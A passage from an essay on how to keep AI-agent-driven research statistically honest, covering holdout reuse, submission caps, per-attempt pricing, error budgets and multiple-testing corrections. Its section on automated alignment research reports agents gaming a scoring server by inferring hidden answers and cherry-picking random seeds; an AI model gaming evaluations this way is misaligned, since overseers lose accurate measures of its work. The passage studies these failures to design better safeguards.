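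A cap also limits how many scripts an agent tries but not how different they are. Shin told the agent not to combine the 2019 method with others, but also suggested "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. In the second search, the agent moved from tuning the method to ranking forecasters by their past errors and correcting for the latest mistake. The correction accounted for most of the improvement on the held-back data. The log contains every step, so readers can see when the agent strayed from the assignment.

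Shin calls the held-back test a guardrail, not proof. Claude may have learned something about growth after 2016 from its training data, even though the figures weren't in its workspace. A researcher who checks the held-back data, revises the method and checks again has also made that data part of the search.

Results can fall much further on held-back data. In *Conformal Kelly*, Ryan (2026) had an agent try about 200 versions of an investment rule on prices of eight funds from 2016 to 2021. Ryan sealed all later prices before the search and, before opening them, registered two final versions, nine comparison portfolios, ten measures of performance and a prediction. The two versions' annual growth fell from 28.5% and 25.8% on the searched data to 8.5% and 7.0% on the sealed data, where holding equal amounts of the eight funds returned 9.5%. Some of the fall must be due to the bear market of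 2022, but the comparison portfolios went through the same market.

Registering a single test kept Ryan from choosing a favourable result, but that test did not detect the most informative failure. The investment rule predicts a range for each fund's return, and the range should contain the actual return 75% of the time. On the sealed data it did so 74.5% of the time, which passed the registered check. Ryan then looked at the years separately, which was not in the plan, and found that the range contained the actual return 59% of the time in 2022 and 84% of the time afterwards.

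### How often held-back data can be reused

Held-back data are expensive, so researchers would like to use them more than once. Machine-learning competitions reuse them constantly, because competitors adjust each submission after seeing how the last one scored against hidden answers. To limit overfitting to those answers, Kaggle restricts how often people can submit.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, replaced the limit on submissions with a limit on what competitors learn from them. Their system publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, a competitor can see at most about 100 improvements, however many entries they submit. The other entries reveal almost nothing about the hidden answers.

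For k submissions and n hidden answers, they prove that the error in the published best score is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of k, the number of submissions. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies its error by ten, but the Ladder's by only about 1.4. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every submission's score. Blum and Hardt also prove that no system can do better than the square root of (log k)/n, where n is the size of the test set, even if competitors choose all their entries in advance.

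*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) handles a wider range of questions. Its method, Thresholdout, compares the answer from the data the analyst has explored with the answer from the held-back data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst has found something peculiar to the explored data, and receives the answer from the held-back data with random noise added. The noise hides the influence of any single record, so the analyst can't gradually learn the quirks of the held-back data.

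Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, the number of held-back records, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about n² times. The n² limit therefore counts only the attempts that overfit. An agent whose findings usually hold up could keep asking for a very long time, but one that often mistakes chance patterns for findings would reach the limit.

Without such restrictions, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, no computationally efficient system can guarantee accurate answers to more than about n³ questions from n data points when each question may depend on earlier answers. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and requires the data to have enough variables. If the analyst fixes the questions beforehand, simple averages can answer exponentially many. *Interactive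 Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowered the limit to about n². An efficient method in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) handles roughly that many, so there is little room for improvement.

In Hardt and Ullman's proof, an analyst uses the answers to identify the hidden records one at a time, then asks a question for which the remaining records give the wrong answer. An economist's agent is unlikely to ask millions of questions for this purpose, so the n² limit matters less in practice than the size of the sample. For a trial with 2,000 participants, the Ladder's formula gives an error of about 8 percentage points, before allowing for the number of submissions. With 50,000 hidden answers, it gives less than 3 points. These figures describe the worst case and leave out an unknown constant. They still suggest that the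 guarantee is too loose to confirm a six-point effect on employment in a trial with 2,000 participants, so most economists should use held-back data only once.

### Automated alignment research

Anthropic has compared search scores with held-out scores in experiments where agents look for better ways to train AI models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked whether a strong model can learn a task from a weaker model's answers, which are often wrong. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

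In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents developed methods on a task about which chatbot answers people prefer, and could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. The researchers then tested the best two methods on mathematics and coding. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, they found no statistically significant improvement.

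Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made their test data part of the search. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the best-scoring one and built the next generation from it. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing their prediction for a single example and checking whether the score rose. This is a simple version of the attack in Hardt and Ullman's proof. The Ladder would make it much harder, because changing one prediction would rarely improve the score by the required margin.

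A cap on submissions did little to stop agents from exploiting the scoring system. Wen and colleagues report that it worked only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same tricks reappeared. This is the most direct evidence against caps so far, though the report gives no detailed results for different limits. Agents can exploit a scoring system with a few well-chosen submissions, but a search that relies on luck needs many more, so a cap should restrain it better.

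In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and compliance with instructions hidden in a document. They scored each method on three to five tests and had to write a fixed description of it before seeing the result. They tried more than 150 methods for most of the behaviours. The method with the best search score beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a further test that the agents never saw. More than a hundred attempts can therefore produce real improvements when the agent has to do well on several tests.

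Agents that searched on a single test did much worse. On hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on the test used in the search. Of three other tests, it closed 69% and 2% of the gap on two and widened it by 12% on the third. Three more teams each searched on a single test of resistance to harmful requests, and their winning methods produced an average change close to zero on the tests they hadn't seen.

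Chen and colleagues retrained the winning method from scratch before scoring it, so luck doesn't explain the 71%. The improvement was real but specific to one test, so held-back examples from that test would probably have confirmed it. The choice of held-back data therefore matters as much as how often researchers use it. An economist who wants to know whether a finding about job training applies elsewhere should hold back whole towns or years, because a random half of the participants would share the same local conditions as the other half.

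The last stages of these searches may also have added little. Chen and colleagues ran separate conversational audits of methods from different parts of the ranking, scoring them from 1 to 10, with lower scores for safer behaviour. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On hidden instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. These scores suggest that a tighter cap might have made little difference, but the audits covered only four methods for each of two behaviours. Later methods also built on earlier ones, so a method's place in the ranking doesn't show how soon the agents could have stopped.

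### Caps on what researchers submit

Institutions that can't see how many analyses researchers run can still count the submissions they receive. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would accept at most six grant applications a year from any principal investigator, after receiving large batches that it suspected were written with AI. A limit like this protects reviewers' time, and a funder can enforce it without access to applicants' computers.

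The effect of a similar cap on publications would depend on how researchers chose what to submit. Suppose they test the 1,000 claims once each, which gives 125 findings, but can publish only 50. If they publish the 50 with the strongest evidence, about 46 will be true and 3 or 4 false, for a false discovery rate of 7%. The cap then works like a stricter significance threshold and leaves 34 of the 80 true findings unpublished. If they choose at random, the rate stays at 36%. If they prefer the most surprising findings, the rate may rise, because surprising claims are less likely to be true.

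People can evade any of these caps by dividing the work. A cap on attempts per claim doesn't stop someone from describing employment, earnings and hours worked as three claims and publishing whichever succeeds. With a cap per person, ten colleagues can each make one attempt, like Denton's ten statisticians. Competitors can open several accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt offer a variant that compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard instead of with the competitor's own best, so it doesn't rely on one account per competitor.

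The equivalent for research would be to cap attempts per data set, counting everyone who uses it. But widely used data sets would soon reach the cap. For the NHANES health survey, any cap low enough to control false positives would have blocked most of the 341 single-factor papers, including those with good questions. A cap also fails if people run unrecorded analyses on their own copies of the data.

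Caps also prevent true discoveries, especially when tests have low power. With 80% power, a cap of one attempt per claim misses 20 of the 100 true claims. With 20% power, the same cap gives 20 true findings and 45 false ones, while ten independent attempts per claim give 89 and 361. The cap lowers the false discovery rate from 80% to 69% but loses 69 true discoveries. Repeated attempts on a single data set would recover fewer of these, because the attempts overlap. A laboratory that can cheaply recheck every lead might still reasonably prefer the longer list, while a government deciding which training programme to fund might not.

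A fixed limit also applies regardless of why a researcher needs another attempt. An economist who finds a coding error in all three permitted analyses can't run a corrected fourth, even if the correction would make the result less striking.

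## Charging for each attempt

If researchers paid for each attempt instead of facing a limit, the economist with the coding error could pay for a fourth analysis. A charge could also restore the restraint that the cost of labour once imposed. Researchers used to run an extra analysis only when they expected it to be worth the cost, and nobody else had to decide how many attempts a claim deserved.

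### What a price does to the 1,000 claims

Let b be how much more a significant result is worth to a researcher than an insignificant one. First attempts at the 1,000 claims produce 125 significant results, so each attempt is worth 0.125b on average. Only 20 of the remaining 875 claims are true, which lowers the average value of a second attempt to 0.067b. A third is worth 0.054b, and later ones approach 0.05b, the value of testing a claim that is certainly false.

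At any price between 0.067b and 0.125b, researchers stop after one attempt, which produces the same 80 true and 45 false findings as a cap of one. At 0.06b, they make two attempts and the false discovery rate is 48%. Below 0.05b, another attempt is always worth making, so they continue until they get a significant result. Above 0.125b, they don't test the claims.

If b is $10,000, an attempt has to cost more than $500 to make false findings unprofitable, and between about $670 and $1,250 to make a researcher stop after one attempt. An attempt now costs only about 32 cents. Labour didn't always cost enough either. A researcher who earned $400 a day and needed a day for each analysis would have stopped after one attempt if b was $5,000, but would have had no reason to stop if b was $10,000.

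Unlike a cap, a price allows more attempts at claims that are more likely to be true. The table shows what happens at a price of 0.1b.

| Base rate | Value of first attempt | Second | Third | Attempts made | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.058b | 0.052b | 0.050b | none | no findings |
| 10% | 0.125b | 0.067b | 0.054b | 1 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.425b | 0.180b | 0.082b | 2 | 9% |

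Researchers often have some idea which of their claims are promising, and a price gives them a reason to act on it. Suppose half of the 1,000 claims have a base rate of 2% and the other half 18%, as in Pollanen's example, and researchers can tell the two halves apart. At a price of 0.1b per attempt, the weaker half isn't worth testing, and each claim in the stronger half is worth one attempt. The researchers report 72 true findings and about 20 false ones, a false discovery rate of 22%. Compared with a cap of one attempt per claim, they lose 8 true findings and avoid about 25 false ones.

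### Setting the cost against the reward

The theory behind such a price comes from work on drug approval. A company that knows its drug is useless can still run a trial and hope for a lucky result. If the trial costs c, approval is worth b and the test has a 5% false positive rate, the company can expect to gain 0.05b and lose c. It will skip the trial only if c is larger than 0.05b. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, concludes that a regulator should set the significance level no higher than c/b. He assumes that good ideas are scarce but that anyone could come up with thousands of bad ones, a strong assumption in 2014 that is easier to accept now.

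This also gives a reason for strict thresholds, which are otherwise hard to justify. A regulator who only wanted the better of two treatments would choose whichever did better in the trial, even by a small margin, which amounts to a significance level of 50%. To justify 5% by caution alone, the regulator would have to weigh the harm of approving a bad treatment about 102 times as heavily as the benefit lost by rejecting a good one. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov estimates that a level of about 15% would deter useless drugs for an average Phase III trial, the large final trial before approval.

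The same rule gives a much stricter level for a coding agent. If each attempt costs 32 cents and b is $10,000, the level that would deter a researcher from testing a hopeless claim is 0.0032%. To keep the level at 5%, each attempt would have to cost $500.

The cost of a test can also limit the share of findings that are false. Suppose a test costs C and a significant result brings a reward R. A researcher who doesn't expect to lose money must have at least a C/R chance of success. The chance that the claim is false and still passes is at most the significance level, here written t. Dividing the second number by the first gives the result that Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*:

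share of findings that are false ≤ tR/C.

At a 5% level and a price of 0.1b, at most half the findings are false. The actual share in the running example is 36%, or 22% if researchers can recognise the weaker claims. The limit is loose, but it can be calculated without knowing the base rate. To guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 25%, the price would have to be 0.2b, and researchers would then test only claims they thought had at least a 20% chance of being true.

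The argument extends to repeated attempts if researchers pay for every attempt and each has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, whatever the earlier results. Each attempt then increases the total they pay in proportion to the risk it adds. Researchers don't have to judge their own claims accurately. Bates and colleagues prove that if more findings are false than the formula allows, the researchers must be losing money as a group.

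Small changes in the cost or the threshold can greatly change the share of approvals that are false. In one example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs 1% of the reward, and only one company in a hundred has a promising drug. The others know that theirs don't work. If the significance threshold is just below 1%, only the promising companies run trials, and about 3% of approvals are false. At 1% the others can break even, and if they all join in, about 93% of approvals are false. Bates and colleagues cite an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidate drugs for every one that reaches a Phase III trial. An agent that suggests hypotheses can produce a similar stock of unpromising claims in any field with a large data set.

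They find that if a trial costs $50 million, the usual American requirement of two successful trials could be looser for drugs worth $1 billion to $10 billion, but may not deter companies from testing unpromising drugs if approval would be worth $100 billion. In their model, a useless drug earns the full reward once regulators approve it. In practice, insurers may refuse to pay for such a drug and patients may sue, so companies probably have less incentive to test unpromising drugs than the model implies.

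### When several tests share one cost

Those models charge for one test at a time, but a single study often tests several things. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, which they revised in February 2026, derive the significance level that a regulator should require for each hypothesis when they are all equally important:

level = C / (b|J|).

C is the cost of the whole study, |J| is the number of hypotheses and b is what each significant result is worth to the researcher. If all the hypotheses are false, the researcher can expect |J| × level significant results, worth b each. The formula sets this expected gain equal to the cost, so the researcher expects no net profit from studying worthless treatments.

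If a study costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, the appropriate significance level for each test is inversely proportional to the number of hypotheses, as in the Bonferroni correction. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, the level stays the same and no correction is necessary. Charging for each test is therefore a substitute for correcting the significance level. If researchers already paid the full price for every test, a journal that also applied a full Bonferroni correction would deter them twice from testing more hypotheses.

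Drug trials are between these extremes. Viviano and colleagues use an estimate that 46% of the cost of a Phase III trial is fixed and the rest depends on the number of patients and hospitals. If 5% is right for one hypothesis, their formula gives these levels:

| Hypotheses | Level from trial costs | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| No limit | 1.4% | 0% |

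The formula also allows larger trials a more lenient significance level because they cost more. Viviano and colleagues say earlier discussions of multiple testing had missed this consequence. They repeated the exercise for experiments on anti-poverty programmes, using funding proposals submitted to the research network J-PAL between 2009 and 2021. In those proposals, doubling the number of programmes tested was associated with costs only about 10% to 16% higher, so the resulting correction is nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

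With a coding agent, almost all of the cost is fixed. If a job-training trial costs $100,000 to run, 100 analyses at 32 cents each add $32. If 5% is the right significance level for one analysis, the formula gives 0.05% for each of the 100, which is almost exactly the Bonferroni correction. The formula also suggests correcting across separate papers when they share a cost. This clearly applies to the American health survey behind the 341 single-factor papers, because taxpayers have already paid for the data and researchers can use them for free in each new paper.

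However, Viviano and colleagues' model assumes that researchers specify their experiments in advance and report every result, and it leaves out p-hacking. It also deals with different treatments or groups of people, not with many ways of testing the same claim. It therefore doesn't cover a researcher who runs 100 regressions and mentions one, and a reader who doesn't know |J| can't use the formula. A variant of the model fits better when a researcher declares every attempt but needs only one success. It requires the chance of at least one false positive to be no higher than C/b.

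### Paying with an error allowance

Each test could also use up part of a limited allowance for false positives. In the simplest version, called alpha-spending, a research group starts with a total significance level of 5% and divides it among its tests. A test at the 1% level uses up one of the five percentage points, and when none are left, the group has to stop testing. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but a group that expects to run thousands of tests can give each one only a tiny share of the allowance.

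Foster and Stine's alpha-investing (2008) lets researchers regain some of the allowance. Aharoni and Rosset (2013) set out its rules in *Generalized Alpha Investing*. In the usual version, the group starts with an allowance of 0.0475, which is 0.05 × 0.95. A failed test at level a reduces the allowance by a/(1 − a), slightly more than a, while a significant result adds 0.05 with no deduction. Researchers can choose the level of each test, provided the allowance covers the deduction for a failure. In the run below, the group risks half its allowance each time.

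| Test | Allowance before | Level | p-value | Significant? | Allowance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.30 | no | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.02 | no | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.001 | yes | 0.062 |
| 4 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.02 | yes | 0.112 |
| 5 | 0.112 | 0.053 | 0.40 | no | 0.056 |

The second and fourth tests have the same p-value, but only the fourth passes, because the group made a discovery in between. This difference is hard to defend claim by claim, but the guarantee applies to the whole series. The expected number of false findings is at most 5% of the sum of 0.95 and the expected number of all findings. Once there are many findings, this is close to a false discovery rate of 5%.

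For the 1,000 claims, about 0.2% is the highest significance level at which findings would, on average, restore as much of the allowance as failures use up. Researchers who tested every claim once at that level would report about 39 true findings and 2 false ones. The false discovery rate would fall to about 5%, much lower than any cap can achieve, but they would miss 61 of the 100 true claims. The starting allowance would cover only about 22 failures at that level, so an unlucky group would have to test at stricter levels and miss more true claims.

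The guarantee holds only if a false claim has no more than the stated chance of passing each test, whatever happened in earlier tests. Repeated analyses of one data set violate this condition. An agent that finds a fluke can change one control variable, get nearly the same result again and gain another 0.05. After a few rounds, it has enough to run a very lenient test of something else. The system therefore needs either fresh data for each test or a rule about which tests count as new.

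*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that holds AI agents to an error budget of this kind. It uses a later method called LORD, which sets each significance level according to how recently the system made its previous discoveries. The agent writes code to develop an idea, but a separate program tests the result. That program compares the p-value with the current level and updates the budget in a single step, so every test the agent runs through it counts against the budget.

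Sargsyan illustrates this with five ideas for improving a program that classifies wines. The second has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass at 5%, but the budget sets its threshold at 0.0025. In simulations, the system kept the false discovery rate near 1%, against a target of 5%, whereas testing 2,000 hypotheses at a fixed 5% level gave a rate of 41%. A rate so far below the target suggests that the system also missed real effects it could have accepted without exceeding 5%.

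Sargsyan's system also uses up data, because each hypothesis gets its own portion of the held-back records. With five hypotheses, each gets a fifth. To keep agents away from these records, Sargsyan built an isolated environment in which the files don't exist, but hasn't yet connected it to the program that manages the budget. Isolation also can't protect public data that come with a standard software library, such as the wine data.

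### Paying with new data

When users of a shared database draw on one error allowance, early users take most of it, and later users have to meet such strict significance levels that they can hardly detect anything. Aharoni, Neuvirth and Rosset proposed in *The quality preserving database* that each user pay for some additional data. The levels still become stricter, but the added data lets later users detect the same effects as earlier ones.

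A user tells the database manager what effect size the test should be able to detect and with what power. Rosset, in *Quality preserving and everlasting databases*, gives a formula for the price. If the database has n records and the user pays for c more, the test may use the level

0.05 × qⁿ × (1 − q^c),

where q is a number slightly below 1. The levels can never add up to more than 5%, however many people use the database. The manager finds the smallest c that gives the user the requested power.

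Suppose q is 0.999 and users want a 95% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, using a test for an effect in one direction. With 2,000 records in the database, a user pays for just under 200 more. With 3,000, the user pays for about 24, and with 5,000, for less than one. As records accumulate, an effect of a given size becomes so much clearer that the stricter levels hardly matter. Aharoni and Rosset reduced the price further by returning some allowance after each discovery, and in typical simulated cases most users paid nothing.

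Rosset imagines diabetes researchers who share a database of 500 people for replicating genetic findings. A team would have to recruit hundreds of participants to replicate a finding independently, but with the shared database it would pay for fewer than five. The database's manager runs each test and tells the user only whether the result is significant, so users have no p-values to compare. The manager's records also include the failed tests that nobody would have published.

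These guarantees don't cover users who choose their next test after seeing the result of the last, which is how coding agents normally work. *The Everlasting Database*, by Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, deals with this by charging two prices. Like Thresholdout, the database checks each question against two sets of records. If the answers roughly agree, the user pays a low price that falls as the total number of questions grows. If they disagree, which is a sign of overfitting, the user may have to pay for a larger replacement database. The old records then become public for anyone to explore freely.

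For users who fix their questions in advance, the bill grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so going from 10 questions to 1,000 triples it. For users who let each answer guide the next question, the bill can grow with the square root of the number of questions, so the same increase can make it ten times as large. The manager doesn't need to know who asked which question or why, so colleagues gain nothing by dividing a search among themselves.

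The main difficulty is the amount of data required. Woodworth and colleagues' formula requires more than 70,000 records at the start to answer questions to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, while an ordinary survey needs about 400 to answer a single question that accurately. The thousandth question requires as many as 38 new records. A technology company that collects data continuously could supply this much, but an economist studying 2,000 trainees would have too few records to start the database.

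### Submission fees

Journals and conferences could charge for submissions without seeing anyone's data. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model authors who have some idea how good their papers are. If submission costs c and publication in a leading journal is worth v, authors submit only when their chance of acceptance is at least c/v. When v is five times c, they need a 20% chance, and if v then doubles while c stays the same, they need only 10%. In the model, c includes the delay in publishing elsewhere, so it is above zero even where submission is free.

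This screening can break down as submissions increase. Editors run out of good reviewers, reviews become less accurate and weak papers have a better chance of acceptance, which encourages more authors to submit them. Bergstrom and Gross note that journals can't raise wages, as an ordinary employer would, because they mostly don't pay reviewers. A submission fee could fund payments to reviewers and discourage the weakest submissions.

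However, a submission fee does very little to limit the search before submission. Researchers pay it once, after they have found something to submit, so it only reduces the value of a significant result. If b is $10,000 and the fee is $100, b falls to $9,900, and it still takes a charge of about $665 per attempt to stop researchers after the first. The fee is also the same for true and false findings.

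A submission fee would work better against searches that researchers spread across many papers. Someone who produces dozens of template papers from one public health survey would have to pay to submit each one. A fee of a few hundred dollars is much more than it costs to write another paper with an agent, so it might make the approach unprofitable.

### Who would pay, and to whom

A single price can't suit researchers whose rewards differ. Suppose that half the 1,000 claims belong to people for whom b is $1,000 and half to people for whom it is $10,000. At $100 an attempt, the first group tests each claim once, but the second has no reason to stop. If people in the second group make up to 100 attempts at each claim, the two groups report 90 true findings and 470 false ones, a false discovery rate of 84%. At $1,000 an attempt, the second group stops after one attempt at each claim, and the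 first, for whom publication is worth less, can't afford to test anything. The rate drops to 36%, but about half of the true findings are lost.

Ability to pay also matters. A doctoral student may value a publication as much as a professor does and still not have $700 for an attempt. A funder could give everyone the same number of vouchers, or the same error allowance, and let them decide how to use it. But a charge discourages another attempt only if researchers give up something they value, which they don't if a grant covers the charge and they can't use the money for anything else.

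Nobody knows b accurately. Viviano and colleagues show that an upper estimate is enough to keep worthless studies unprofitable, since anyone with less to gain has even less reason to run them. But overestimating b also deters good research. In the running example, the highest price that allows a first attempt is only 1.9 times the lowest price that prevents a second, so an estimate of b that is double the true value can stop testing altogether.

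A charge per analysis would also fall on people who aren't searching for a favourable result. At $670 each, the 1,755 estimates that Gao and Xiao used to check ten published papers would have cost more than $1 million. Among those who are searching, a fixed price encourages the attempts most likely to produce a false positive. If two analyses of a false claim have a correlation of 0.9 and the first fails, the second has about a 2% chance of producing a false positive, compared with 5% for an independent one. A researcher who pays the same for either will therefore prefer to change the outcome or the group of people studied rather than a control variable.

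Charging only for tests on held-back data avoids much of this. Woodworth and colleagues intend their database to let researchers explore public records freely and without limit, and to charge them for confirming a result. Researchers can then debug their code and check other people's papers without paying, and the revenue from confirmations can buy more data.

This also limits who could collect the money. AI companies already charge for computing, but they earn more when researchers make more attempts. A surcharge of hundreds of dollars on statistical work would also send customers to a competitor or to a model they can run on their own computers. Journals can't charge for every attempt because they see only what authors submit. A statistical agency or a hospital that keeps its outcome data on its own server can record and charge for every test, but not after it has let people download the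 data.

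## Correcting the statistics for the number of attempts

Once people have downloaded a data set, nobody can cap or charge for the analyses they run on it, but readers can demand stronger evidence from anyone who tried many. Statistical correction lets an agent try any number of analyses, but requires its best p-value to be low enough to be surprising after that many attempts. Gunsilius and colleagues favour this approach because fixing the whole analysis in the prompt, or holding back part of the data, takes away the flexibility that makes an agent useful.

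### Correcting a list of ten p-values

Suppose the economist tests whether job training affects ten outcomes. Five of the p-values are 0.05 or lower, and the other five lie between 0.13 and 0.81. The table shows the five lowest and the limits they must meet under three standard corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
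| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value must be 0.005 or lower to count as significant, and only the lowest one here is. Multiplying each p-value by ten and comparing it with 0.05 gives the same result. If the programme has no effect on any outcome, the chance of one or more false positives is at most 5%, however strongly the outcomes are correlated.

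Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly more lenient. It compares the lowest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next lowest with 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In this example, two outcomes pass.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the number of low p-values with the number that chance would produce. If training had no effect, the economist would expect 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 p-values below 0.02. There are four, so chance might account for 0.2 of the four, or 5%. The procedure finds the most lenient cut-off at which this estimated share is no higher than 5%. To apply it, the economist ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the p-value at rank k with a limit of k × 0.05/10. She accepts the last p-value that is within its limit and all the lower ones. Four outcomes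 pass. The third passes even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its limit, because the fourth is within its own limit.

*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (Lazic, 2021) describes a simpler calculation that Steinfatt proposed in 1979. If researchers run 1,000 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 50 significant results. If they find 68, as many as 74% of those findings may be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction in effect tightens the cut-off until that percentage falls to 5%.

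If researchers test each of the 1,000 claims in the running example once, Benjamini–Hochberg leaves about 39 true findings and 2 false ones, the same as alpha-investing at a level of 0.2%. A Bonferroni correction across all 1,000 claims leaves about 10 true findings and almost certainly no false ones.

### What stronger evidence costs

Researchers who try many analyses of one claim need to correct for the number they tried on it. For 100 attempts, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 5% to 0.05%. A typical real effect of 2.8 standard errors then reaches significance only 25% of the time instead of 80%. A larger sample can restore the lost power.

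| Attempts | Corrected level | Power of one attempt | Data needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 1 × |
| 10 | 0.5% | 50% | 1.7 × |
| 100 | 0.05% | 25% | 2.4 × |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 10% | 3.1 × |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 4% | 3.7 × |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 0.4% | 5.0 × |

The amount of data grows much more slowly than the number of attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts requires only about two thirds of the original sample in addition. This is because extreme results become rare very quickly under a normal distribution, so a slightly larger effect, measured in standard errors, can meet a much stricter level. For N attempts, the required sample is

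[(z + 0.84) / 2.80]²

times the original, where z is the number of standard errors needed for significance at a level of 0.05/N. For 100 attempts, z is 3.48.

Published figures from genetics match the formula. In *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, a threshold about 15 times stricter increases the number of patients needed for 80% power from 5,270 to 6,160, the same 17% increase that the formula gives. According to *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)*, a strict Bonferroni correction may reduce power only slightly in samples of tens of thousands, but is too severe for rare diseases, where researchers can't recruit that many patients.

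The best argument for correction is that the required sample grows much more slowly than the number of attempts. A job-training trial with 2,000 participants would need about 4,800 to keep the same power after correcting for 100 attempts, and 7,400 after correcting for 10,000. An economist who knows in advance that an agent will try many analyses can plan a larger sample. For trials with several main outcomes, *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* recommends using the Bonferroni level to calculate sample size, because it is simple and controls errors acceptably up to a correlation of 0.6 between outcomes. With an existing data set, the economist can't add participants and has to accept the loss of power.

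The loss depends on how much the attempts overlap, as the running example shows.

| Rule for each of the 1,000 claims | True findings | False findings | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent attempts at 5% | 100 | 895 | 90% |
| 100 independent attempts at 0.05% | 100 | 44 | 31% |
| 100 identical attempts at 0.05% | 25 | fewer than 1 | 2% |
| 100 identical attempts at 0.05%, 2.4 times the data | 80 | fewer than 1 | below 1% |

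Identical attempts are an extreme case, but 100 regressions on one data set may be closer to 100 identical attempts than to 100 independent tests. If so, correcting for the number of attempts removes most of the true findings.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Investment researchers correct for searching with Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio, which builds on their formula for the expected best of N worthless strategies. If SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio, SR₀ is that expected best and s is the standard error of SR, then

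deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) / s],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The standard error allows for lopsided returns and for extreme gains and losses. The result is one minus the p-value from a test of whether the strategy's true ratio is above SR₀ rather than above zero. Researchers usually look for at least 95%.

Suppose a strategy has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1 over 1,250 trading days, about five years. That is 3.5 standard errors above zero, which would be very strong evidence if it were the only strategy tried. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 97.5% if the strategy was the best of ten independent trials, 84% if it was the best of 100, and 61% if it was the best of 1,000.

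The method is stricter than its 95% threshold suggests. With 100 independent trials, a strategy needs a Sharpe ratio about 4.2 standard errors above zero to reach 95%, whereas a one-sided Bonferroni correction requires 3.3. A search through 100 worthless strategies would produce a passing result about 0.15% of the time instead of 5%. This is because the formula adds the full margin of error of a single strategy to SR₀, although the best ratio among 100 strategies varies much less than that. Researchers who want a 5% false positive rate therefore reject more real strategies than necessary.

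### When the list of tests depends on the data

All these corrections depend on which tests are counted together, and researchers have a lot of freedom in deciding that. Lazic describes an experiment with two types of mice and three doses of a drug. The standard analysis produces three p-values, which researchers rarely correct. If the same experiment measures 20,000 genes, they usually correct across all the genes within one comparison of doses, but not across the different comparisons. Correcting within several small groups of tests is weaker than correcting across all the tests at once.

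Benjamini–Hochberg has the opposite weakness, because testing more outcomes can help a result pass. If the economist added 20 outcomes that training is certain to change, such as hours spent in class, the limit for the outcome with a p-value of 0.041 would rise from 0.025 to 0.042. That outcome would now pass, although the evidence for it is the same.

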